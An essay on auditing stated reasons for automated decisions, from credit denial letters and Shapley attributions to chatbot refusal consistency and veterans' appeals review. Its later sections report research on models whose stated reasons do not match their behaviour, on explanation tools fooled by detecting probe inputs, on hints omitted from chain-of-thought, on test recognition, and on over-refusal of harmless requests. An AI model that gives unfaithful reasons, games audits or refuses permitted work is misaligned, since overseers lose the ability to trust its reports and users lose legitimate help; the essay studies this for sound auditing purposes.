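The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives a denied applicant. The lender can pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average, either for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing minimum or for all applicants.

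| | Payment history | Credit utilisation | Length of credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 25 | 10 | 75 |
| Average for just-passing applicants | 48 | 30 | 14 | 92 |
| Her shortfall against them | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Average for all applicants | 45 | 38 | 20 | 103 |
| Her shortfall against them | 5 | 13 | 10 | 28 |

The applicant's main problem is payment history if the lender compares her with people who just passed. If the lender compares her with everyone, her main problem is credit utilisation, and payment history drops to last place. A letter that gives two reasons would list payment history and utilisation under the first method, but utilisation and length of credit under the second. Both letters are lawful, and a lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability.

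The letters lead to different advice. If she raised payment history and utilisation to the just-passing averages, she would have 48 + 30 + 10 = 88 points and the lender would reject her again. If she raised utilisation and length of credit to the averages for all applicants, she would have 40 + 38 + 20 = 98 and pass. These results depend on the numbers in the example, so they don't show that the second method is better in general. The second letter's advice would also take years to follow, because she would need a longer credit history.

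To judge whether a denial letter gives the real reasons, an auditor has to ask what the lender compared the applicant with, and should check that it uses the same comparison for everyone. A lender that could switch methods between applicants could avoid citing an awkward factor. And if two lenders use different methods, an auditor who counts their reason codes could conclude that they reject people for different reasons, even if their models are identical.

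### Dividing up a score with Shapley values

The commentary's methods require a separate score for each factor. Many machine-learning models don't produce such scores because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Lenders that use these models often turn to Shapley values, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a tool that adapts Shapley values to explain machine-learning models.

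For a rejected applicant, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a reference applicant and note the model's score for her.
2. Replace the reference applicant's values with the rejected applicant's, one factor at a time, and note how far the score falls at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors.
4. Average the falls for each factor.

The averages add up to the gap between the two scores, which is much of the method's appeal. Thirty factors produce more than a billion combinations of replaced and unreplaced values, so the software usually estimates the averages from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

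On the simple points system, the order makes no difference. If the reference is a group of applicants and the lender averages over them, the Shapley values equal the shortfalls in the table, which are 8, 5 and 4 against just-passing applicants, or 5, 13 and 10 against everyone. The lender therefore still has to choose whom to compare her with.

The order in which factors are considered matters when they interact. Suppose another model gives the reference applicant 100 points and passes anyone with at least 85. It takes off 20 points for a default or an account in collection, but only once if the applicant has both, since they often come from the same unpaid debt. It takes off another 12 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 68.

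In half of the possible orders, the default goes in before the collection account and contributes all 20 points. In the other half, it goes in after the collection account and contributes nothing. The default and the collection account therefore each have a Shapley value of (20 + 0)/2 = 10. The short history always subtracts 12 points.

| Method | Default | Account in collection | Short history |
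|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Add one problem to the reference applicant's file | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Remove one problem from the rejected applicant's file | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The Shapley method ranks the short history first, though the model penalises unpaid debts more heavily. If she waited until her history was long enough, she would have 80 points and fail again. If she cleared both the default and the collection account, she would have 88 and pass. All the figures in the table are correct, but they measure different things about the model. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its own two methods. It doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a model like this one, which has no separate scores to compare.

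Shapley methods also differ in how they fill in the factors that the software has not yet replaced. One version uses values typical of people who resemble the applicant on the factors already replaced. If people in her postcode tend to have short credit histories, this version can attribute part of the denial to her postcode, even when the model never uses postcodes. A lender that put this result in a letter would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the model scored. Another version takes values from other applicants' files regardless of resemblance. It avoids that mistake but can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

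### A bouncer who lies about the dress code

The discussion so far has assumed an honest lender. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan considered a dishonest one in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020). In their analogy, a bouncer turns a man away from a club because of his race but tells him that his shoes break the dress code. The man knows what shoes he is wearing, but he can't see whether the bouncer lets in other people who wear them.

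Le Merrer and Trédan showed that a lender can hide the real reason for an automated denial. If its model rejects an applicant because of a forbidden factor, the lender can always construct another rule that rejects her using only permitted factors, then present that rule as the explanation. The explanation fits everything she knows, so no applicant can detect the lie from her own decision and explanation alone.

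Two applicants could detect a false explanation if they matched on every permitted factor and the lender accepted only one of them, but they would have to find each other. Ten permitted factors with five bands each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible profiles. Real applicants cluster in some of these profiles, but two strangers comparing letters would still rarely match on all ten factors. Le Merrer and Trédan likewise found that an outsider who collected several explanations had little chance of detecting the lie in practical settings.

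An auditor with access to the model has a much better chance, because she can change the forbidden factor in a real file and keep everything else the same. An applicant can't safely try this, since lying on a loan application to a bank is a federal crime in the United States. An examiner could use the lender's records. Lenders generally have to keep applications for 25 months, but when a computer makes the decision, the commentary lets them keep only the information they entered. Those inputs would be enough to rerun a denial if the lender had also kept the version of the model that made it.

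Access does not help an auditor who relies on an explanation tool that the lender can fool, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP explain a decision by feeding the model many altered copies of a file, which often look unlike any real applicant's. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these copies. In their test on German credit data, the model decided real cases by gender but switched to a harmless rule about the size of loan payments relative to income when the detector spotted an altered copy. The tools then tended to attribute the model's decisions to the loan payments. This worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP.

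A simple rate audit would have caught that model. If it decides every real case by gender, it accepts everyone of one gender and rejects everyone of the other, whatever the explanation tool reports. Such a gap would also be strong evidence of the intentional discrimination that Regulation B still prohibits. Counting would help much less against a lender that used a forbidden factor in only a few borderline cases.

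In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, including Le Merrer and Trédan, studied how to audit a platform that gives an auditor fairer answers than it gives its users. They showed that the platform can easily fool an auditor who checks its answers against a public dataset. An auditor with private knowledge of the right answers does better, because the platform can't adjust its responses to match cases it doesn't know about. In an audit of a lender, that knowledge might come from past loans whose outcomes only the auditor has.

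*ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, takes a cryptographic approach. The operator commits to one model in advance and keeps it secret. With each explanation, it supplies a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed version of LIME on that model. This would stop a lender from using a second model for its letters. But LIME's explanation might still not be the most useful one, and the applicant would still need assurance that the settings were fair.

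These attacks show what a lender could do, but they are not evidence that lenders commonly do it. Honest disagreement between methods is probably the more common cause of misleading letters, since it doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and a court in Vienna asked the EU Court of Justice what this meant.

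In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach her result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand the decision from either. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough.

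That requires more than an American letter, in which the lender can write only "length of credit history". In the example with the unpaid debt, a European lender could tell the applicant that clearing both the default and the collection account would have raised her score from 68 to 88. She would know what to do, and an auditor could test the claim by making those changes and running the model again. The lender could still choose which changes to name, because several different ones may each be enough. On the simple points system, any changes that added 15 points would be enough. The American applicant has one advantage, since the lender must send her its reasons or tell her that she can have them, whereas in the Austrian case the applicant has to ask.

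Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation merely by invoking secrecy. The company must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. EU law also rules out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

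This arrangement could help with the bouncer problem, because an authority that holds the model can compare the explanation with what the model does. The authority would have to run tests, though, since an official may learn little more from reading the formula than the customer would. The Austrian case warranted investigation, because the Vienna court noted that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer described her creditworthiness as particularly good, although she had been refused a 10-euro phone contract because of its assessment.

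## Whether a language model's stated reason predicts its refusals

An auditor can often start testing a chatbot's stated reasons with an ordinary paid account, whereas a data protection authority can't test a credit company's explanation until the company hands over its model. If the chatbot refuses a request and cites a rule, the auditor can send other requests that the rule covers and count how often the chatbot follows it. This consistency test combines reading reasons with counting decisions.

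### From a reason to a prediction

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They measure "counterfactual simulatability", or whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's other answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer the same for penguins. If it then answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is correct.

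An auditor can apply the method to a refusal like this:

1. Write down the stated reason as a rule.
2. Collect matched requests that differ from the original in one or two respects, including some that the rule would refuse and some that it would allow.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the chatbot's answers work out what the rule implies for each request. Set aside any request for which it implies nothing.
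4. Send each remaining request several times, in fresh conversations.
5. Count how often the chatbot did what the rule implied.

Chen and colleagues call the final share the explanation's precision. They also measure the variety of cases an explanation covers. This matters because a vague reason can go largely untested if nearly all its requests are set aside at step 3. The auditor should therefore report how many requests each reason covered as well as how often the chatbot followed it.

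Refusals suit this test because the reader only has to predict whether the chatbot will answer. By contrast, nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary from an explanation of what it should include, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out.

On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, meaning that the answers people inferred from them for related questions matched the model's actual answers about 80% of the time. GPT-4 explained, for example, that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because few people there eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations, so a reviewer can't pick out the predictive ones by reading them.

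A figure of 80% is hard to interpret, because a reader might have predicted most of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had readers predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

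If readers are right 70% of the time without the reason and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed only in age. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as the readers. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the tested models. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which is some evidence that it contains information about how the model decides. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used human readers as well as models and also found that explanations helped.

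But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than make it swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men. Refusals probably have more in common with moral dilemmas like this one, where the average gain was only 6%, than with diabetes cases, where it was 43%.

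Some failures come from chance. If a chatbot refuses the same request three times out of five, any rule that always gives the same answer to that request will be wrong at least 40% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that random variation alone would have limited one model's gain to 78%, but its actual gain was 36%, so chance explained only a minority of the shortfall. An auditor can make the same comparison using the repeats at step 4.

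The auditor also needs a control for the effect of editing a request at all. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, mostly about films and people, and then asked which option they had ruled out and why. The models often complained that an option's profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again, and in a separate run added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Adding the missing fact changed the models' choice clearly more often than adding the irrelevant sentence in only one of three set-ups. So if a chatbot refuses a medical question because nothing shows that the user is a nurse, the auditor should try adding evidence that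 she is and, in a separate run, an equally long remark about the weather.

### Flyers about Xi, Trump and King Charles

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ran an experiment that allows a rough consistency test. The experiment, reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), tested 10 models from six companies with prompts about leaders and institutions in 10 jurisdictions. In five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board wrote seven prompts, applied each to four leaders or institutions per jurisdiction, and sent each version to each model five times. Excluding technical failures, it collected 13,524 responses.

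Two of the prompts asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. The Board counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal. The Board's automated labels agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. For both groups, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions on leaders and nearly all requests involving violence, so the gap did not reflect a general reluctance to discuss restrictive countries.

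These rates show that the jurisdiction made a difference, but not what rule, if any, the models were applying. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it couldn't make one about him "or any other political leader". When it refused a flyer about Turkey's president, it added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." A reviewer who read only these refusals might conclude that Anthropic had a strict but even-handed policy, because she would not see the flyers that the model did write.

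The model wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The table compares its refusals with two rules taken from its stated reasons. The second rule is based on the model's remark that a flyer about Xi could put people at risk, with the Board's restrictive jurisdictions counted as the risky ones.

| Leader | Flyers refused, out of 5 | "No political leaders" implies | "Nothing that puts people at risk" implies |
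|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | Refuse | Write |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | Refuse | Write |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | Refuse | Write |
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | Refuse | Write |
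| King Charles (UK) | 0 | Refuse | Write |

Excluding the Xi flyers, which supplied the rules, leaves 40 requests. The model refused 21 of them, so it followed its stated rule against political leaders 53% of the time. Someone who knew only that it had refused the Xi flyers, and guessed that it would refuse the rest, would have been right equally often, so the stated rule has a gain of zero over that guess. The rule about risk correctly predicts 32 of the 40 responses (80%), which reduces the errors from 19 to 8, a gain of 58%. These figures are rough because there are only eight leaders, but the model clearly did not apply the even-handed policy in practice.

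The rule about risk may be closer to the truth, but the Board's prompts are not enough to tell. Each flyer was for a protest in the leader's own country, so the model might have been reacting to the leader or to the danger protesters would face there. An auditor could test which it was by asking for a flyer about Xi for a protest in Brisbane. The Board suggests that protesters there might also get less help, but it did not test this. Neither explanation fits Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal and reasonably safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions.

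Gemini 3 Pro's refusals matched its stated rule even less well. It refused three of the five flyers about Xi, and in one case the stated reason was that it does not produce "content that attacks or critiques specific world leaders". But it wrote all 30 flyers requested about six other leaders, including Erdoğan. Llama 4 Maverick often gave no reason beyond being unable to help, so those refusals provided no rule to test.

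The Board did not try to establish what caused the pattern, and it warns that a model's reasons are not a reliable account of its behaviour. The cause could be the training data, later training, or deliberate restrictions. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data and evidence that this material can influence answers about China. This could plausibly be a hidden cause of some of the refusals, but it would not explain those about the King of Thailand.

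The results may also be out of date, because companies have since released newer models. The Board tested only particular versions, in English, through cloud services rather than the apps most people use. Its prompts are simple enough that anyone could repeat the test on current models.

### Asking for the rules first

An auditor can also ask a model for its rules before sending it any requests. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models, for each of 45 categories of harmful request, when they would refuse, when they would comply, and whether the framing of a request made a difference. Mittal then sent each model requests in fresh conversations and scored how often it behaved as its stated rules implied.

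The scores averaged 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse every request for religious proselytising, yet it complied with all ten, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Here the stated rule was clearly worse than the behaviour, and making the model obey it would make the model less useful.

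Much of the inconsistency appeared when Mittal tested the models on requests that other researchers had reworded, for instance in slang or another language. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded ones. A rule against a category of harm covers both versions, so a test with only the original wording would have made the models look much more consistent.

The method may still exaggerate the gap. Mittal pressed the models for precise, testable commitments, which could have pushed them towards stricter rules than they would otherwise state. These were also general rules, whereas a chatbot's reason for refusing a particular request is about that request. On the other hand, o4-mini's high score covers only 32 of the 45 categories, because it stated no usable rule for the other 13.

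### What visible reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a better record of a decision than a sentence written afterwards. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the chain of thought influences whether a model refuses. To locate the turning point, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. They chose requests on which different reasoning led to different outcomes, so their results don't show how often the reasoning determines whether a model refuses.

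A model's stated reasoning can influence its decision and still omit something important. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, and an honest account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

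Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low rates for the first two models do not apply to reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on how the responses are scored. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

Users may see even less than the reasoning contains. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer and searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint.

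| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the models followed a professor's hint, they mentioned it in both their reasoning and their answer in 59% of cases. They were more likely to leave a hint out of the answer when it came from information they should not have had. A keyword search is crude, because a model can mention a "source" without meaning the hint, or describe the hint in other words. But the difference is large enough that an auditor who sees only the final text of refusals should ask the operator for the reasoning too.

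In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into their reasoning the thought that they should leave out an obvious choice. In one case, the inserted thought was that the model must avoid Einstein because the model hated humans. The models usually left the item out. When asked why, they tended to give respectable but unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

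With these extreme thoughts, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the planted reason 5% of the time, and two Qwen models did so 1% and 18% of the time. With milder thoughts, such as a concern about sugary drinks, the rates rose to between 14% and 71%. About a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the extreme thoughts had kept the item, so there was no omission to explain, but excluding those responses would raise its rate only to about 7%. The experiment is artificial, but the researchers knew the real reason, which is rare. The results suggest that asking a chatbot afterwards why it refused is a particularly poor way to learn the real reason.

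Better models may still give reasons that don't reliably predict their refusals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, and found that each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also saw improvement with size among small open models, but no clear trend among proprietary ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete a task, and that models sometimes keep writing after they have settled on an answer. A simple refusal probably takes little working out, so a model may write its reasoning after it has already decided to refuse.

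Evidence from the newest models is mixed. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) write that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its visible reasoning than earlier models, and that OpenAI's tests suggested this reasoning was less faithful in some situations. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. Davies and Bearman recommend several kinds of test, because a model might invent a justification, do its actual reasoning outside the text, or hide information in its choice of words. None of the three leading developers they examined (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) reports results for all three problems.

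### When a filter made the decision

All of this assumes the model made the decision. Many companies also run separate filters that can block a request before the model sees it or stop the model partway through a reply. In those cases, no explanation the model writes can be the reason for the block, even if it fits the policy. Li and colleagues found that filters had blocked 2% of the harmful requests in their study, and excluded those cases when they analysed the models' refusals.

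An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, explained that the company's filters could stop a reply from Claude without adding a refusal message, so developers had to write their own. A user might therefore read a polite explanation written by the app's developer rather than by Claude or the filter. The current version also describes a category and an explanation that come with the stopped reply. An auditor can turn that category into a rule and test it in the usual way, but she would be testing the filter rather than Claude.

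Counting a filter's blocks as a model's refusals can distort a study. When Microsoft's filter blocked a request to o4-mini about hunting down a human, Mittal counted it as a refusal by the model, so some of o4-mini's high consistency score may come from the filter. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' filters before its test, so it could attribute the refusals to the models with more confidence. But people who use the same models with filters on may meet more refusals than the Board counted. If operators log which component stopped each request, auditors can leave the filters on and still tell the two kinds of refusal apart. A lender likewise needs to record whether its scoring model or a loan officer rejected an application.

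### Consistent behaviour under a bad or hidden rule

A chatbot can pass the consistency test by consistently following a bad rule. Gemini 3 Pro refused nine of ten flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and almost all of its responses about those monarchs cited legal penalties, such as those under lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. It wrote all five flyers about King Charles, whose country does not enforce such a law. The legal reason predicts these decisions well, but the Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai and Cambodian speech laws do not apply. o4-mini was the most consistent model in Mittal's study, but when it was given harmless requests written to sound harmful, every response that Mittal could score was a refusal.

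Consistency is only one check. Once an auditor knows that a rule predicts the refusals, she can compare it with the policy and decide whether the rule is sound. It is also more useful to find the rule the chatbot follows, even a bad one, than a good rule it ignores. If foreign speech laws explain Gemini's refusals, for example, Google knows what to change. If Google had believed the stated rule about world leaders, it might have rewritten a policy that had no effect.

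Hidden rules are harder to audit. Gatekeeper C, which matches keywords but gives a stock reason about serious harm, will pass if every harmful request in the test contains a listed word and no harmless one does. The auditor has to include requests on which the keyword rule and the stated rule disagree. She would catch the bouncer who lies about the dress code the same way, by sending in another man with the same shoes. If the two rules agreed on every possible request, users would have little reason to care which was real.

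In practice, an auditor can test only a few possible requests, and she has to suspect a hidden rule before she can design cases to reveal it. The Oversight Board thought to compare jurisdictions because it had already handled cases about government pressure on social media. If the Board had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on Xi, Mohammed bin Salman and King Vajiralongkorn, the model would have followed its rule against political leaders 15 times out of 15.

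A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such recognition. They warn that their measure describes average behaviour and may not be enough where a single failure would be serious. If 300 random cases show no breach of the stated rule, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1%, and a hidden rule that applies to a single country or name could easily affect fewer cases than that.

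## Whether reviewing reasons improves decisions

An auditor who reports bad reasons presumably hopes the gatekeeper will then make better decisions. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Its lawyers checked a random sample of its judges' reasoning for more than a decade, with no measurable benefit.

### A random draw among veterans' appeals

The Board hears veterans' appeals of government decisions on their benefits, mostly for disability. A veteran who loses there can go to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which often sends the case back for a new decision (a remand). The law requires the Board to give written reasons for its findings, so the court can remand a decision because the explanation is inadequate, without finding that the veteran deserved the benefit.

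*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied a programme that the Board ran to measure its accuracy and reduce remands. From 2003 to 2016, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions and sent them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct it before the Board issued the opinion.

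Because the drafts were selected at random, the reviewed and unreviewed groups had much the same mix of difficult cases, careless judges and determined veterans. Any difference between them in outcomes, beyond what chance would produce, must therefore come from the review. If the attorneys had chosen which drafts to read, they might have picked the difficult ones, which the court remands more often anyway. Their review could then have looked harmful even if it helped.

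In data on nearly 600,000 cases, Ho and colleagues found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and they describe their estimates as precise. As a rough calculation, suppose the attorneys reviewed 5% of 600,000 drafts, veterans appealed 8% of all decisions, and the court remanded three-quarters of those. The margin of error for the difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would be about 0.3 percentage points for appeal rates and just under 2 points for remand rates among appealed decisions. The sample was therefore probably large enough to detect any effect large enough to matter.

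Reviewing reasons may still be able to improve decisions, because the attorneys objected to fewer than one draft in ten. Suppose they objected to 6%, and every judge who received a memorandum then wrote an opinion the court would uphold. If those drafts were otherwise typical, the remand rate among appealed decisions would have fallen from 75% to about 70%. The programme did not achieve even that, but it could not have achieved much more without finding more errors.

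### How the Board could report 94% accuracy

In 2018, the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before, and reported that 94% of its decisions were accurate, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research opinion article by two of the researchers. Yet in fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the court remanded, at least in part, over 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

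These two figures can both be true. The Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, that is at most about 80 appeals, of which the court would remand about 64. If all the other decisions were sound, the Board's accuracy would be 93.6%. That is a best case, since veterans may accept a bad decision for the same reasons that social media users do.

The Board looks much worse when the comparison is limited to decisions that both its attorneys and the court had read. The attorneys identified defective rationales one-sixth as often as the court did. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back about three-quarters of them. Veterans may have appealed the weakest of these decisions, but the attorneys would have passed few weak ones if they had applied the court's standard.

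The attorneys used a far more deferential standard than the court. Board officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, that the attorneys had to respect the judges' discretion and so looked only for "undebatable" errors (Curda 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). Most of the team, as well as its chief, had to agree before anyone could send a judge a memorandum. The court asks whether the Board has explained its decision adequately, a standard closer to the Canadian one in *Vavilov*. A thin explanation can easily fail the court's test without containing an undebatable error.

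The Board's accuracy figure had depended on its definition of an error from the start. In 2002, GAO found that the Board was counting mistakes in a decision's format as errors, even though they would not have led the court to reverse or remand the decision. Without them, the Board's accuracy for fiscal year 2001 would have been 92%, higher than the figure it reported.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because every error the attorneys found reduced the accuracy rate that the Board wanted to report. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write that the Board used the programme to "mollify" Congress. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the quality review office. In SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, he says that some of the Board's best attorneys were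 producing "an essentially arbitrary number". Some of those attorneys may sincerely have believed that judges deserved deference, but the Board still had a reason to prefer a lenient standard. An AI company that grades its own chatbot's refusals has a similar reason.

### What the Board changed

By fiscal year 2022, the Board was sampling enough cases to measure its chosen kind of error quite precisely. Its attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in appeals under a new system, an accuracy rate of 91.9% with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. But judges could ignore the memoranda about these errors, and nobody tracked whether they corrected them, so the Board could detect a mistake and still send it to the veteran. About three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanations, and the Board had not studied why these were so common.

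GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) includes later updates on the Board's response. In December 2024, the Board renamed its "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate" and adopted written procedures for calculating it. A second official now checks the figure. Judges now have 10 days to say whether they will correct an error, and according to the Board, most were agreeing to do so by July 2025. The Board also tells judges each month which of their decisions the court has remanded, and officials say these cases now go back to the judge who signed the original decision.

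The monthly reports seem more promising than the agreement rate because they show judges what the court objected to. Judges could agree to correct every error the attorneys found even if the attorneys missed most of the errors the court would find. As of March 2025, the Board had not finished its plan for studying the causes of errors and remands. It had also rejected GAO's advice to study consistency among its judges, arguing that pressure to be consistent would threaten their independence. A bill introduced in the 119th U.S. Congress would require the Board to notify the staff who drafted a decision when the court remands it, and to send them the court's order.

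### Whether the court was right

A remand doesn't prove that the Board's decision was wrong. The Board points out that most remands come from joint motions, in which lawyers for the veteran and the government agree to send the case back without a ruling from a judge. Court officials reply that the parties generally agree to a remand because the government has made an error or needs more information.

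Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, describe what happened to 225 issues that the court remanded in early 2011. The Board eventually granted the benefit for 32 of them (14%) on evidence it already had, and for another 60 on new evidence. Ridgway and Ames conclude that in those cases, the remand helped mainly by keeping the file open longer.

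Ames therefore co-wrote one article arguing that these remands rarely correct a wrong outcome, and another that used remands to evaluate the Board's attorneys. The two are compatible because the Board itself had made reducing remands the programme's goal. But a fall in remands would have shown only that the Board's opinions satisfied the court more often, not that more veterans received the right benefits.

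Remands of Social Security disability cases look more useful. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, cite a finding that 66% of claimants who won a remand from a federal court eventually received benefits. The comparable figure for the veterans' issues is 41%, counting grants based on new evidence. Both figures overstate how many errors the courts corrected, since a claimant's health may decline while she waits. Still, the Social Security Administration itself asks the court to send the case back in about 15% of appeals, because its lawyers cannot defend the decision under agency policy.

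Gelbach and Marcus nevertheless doubt that correcting individual errors justifies the cost. In fiscal year 2015, the agency paid about $38 million towards the legal fees of claimants who won in court. That would have paid for about 240 more agency judges, an increase of 18%. The courts corrected at most six or seven errors per agency judge, so if lighter caseloads had helped each judge avoid seven errors, the money would have been better spent on hiring.

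They think a stronger argument for court review is that federal judges can learn from seeing many appeals together. A judge who keeps seeing the same flaw can trace it to a biased official or a misleading guidance document, then press the agency to fix the cause. A chatbot auditor can do the same if she records which rule or instruction caused each bad refusal.

Agencies do not always let their staff learn from reviewers. The Social Security Administration has instructed its judges not to consider the decisions of federal district courts, partly because it wants one national policy. Gelbach and Marcus interviewed judges at two of its hearing offices, one with few remands from federal court and one with many. Judges in the office with few remands valued the court's rulings and circulated summaries of them twice a year. Judges in the other office complained that federal judges did not understand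 their work, and had no such system. The summaries may have prevented errors, but the judges who circulated them may also have valued the court's rulings because the court seldom criticised them.

### How far reviewers agree

An operator can learn little from reviewers who contradict each other. In an earlier report for the government, *A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts* (2016), Gelbach and Marcus found that the federal court in Brooklyn remanded disability cases at about twice the rate of the court in Manhattan. Both courts follow the precedents of the same appeals court, so a difference in binding law can't easily explain the gap. But the two courts review decisions from different hearing offices, and some offices may make more mistakes.

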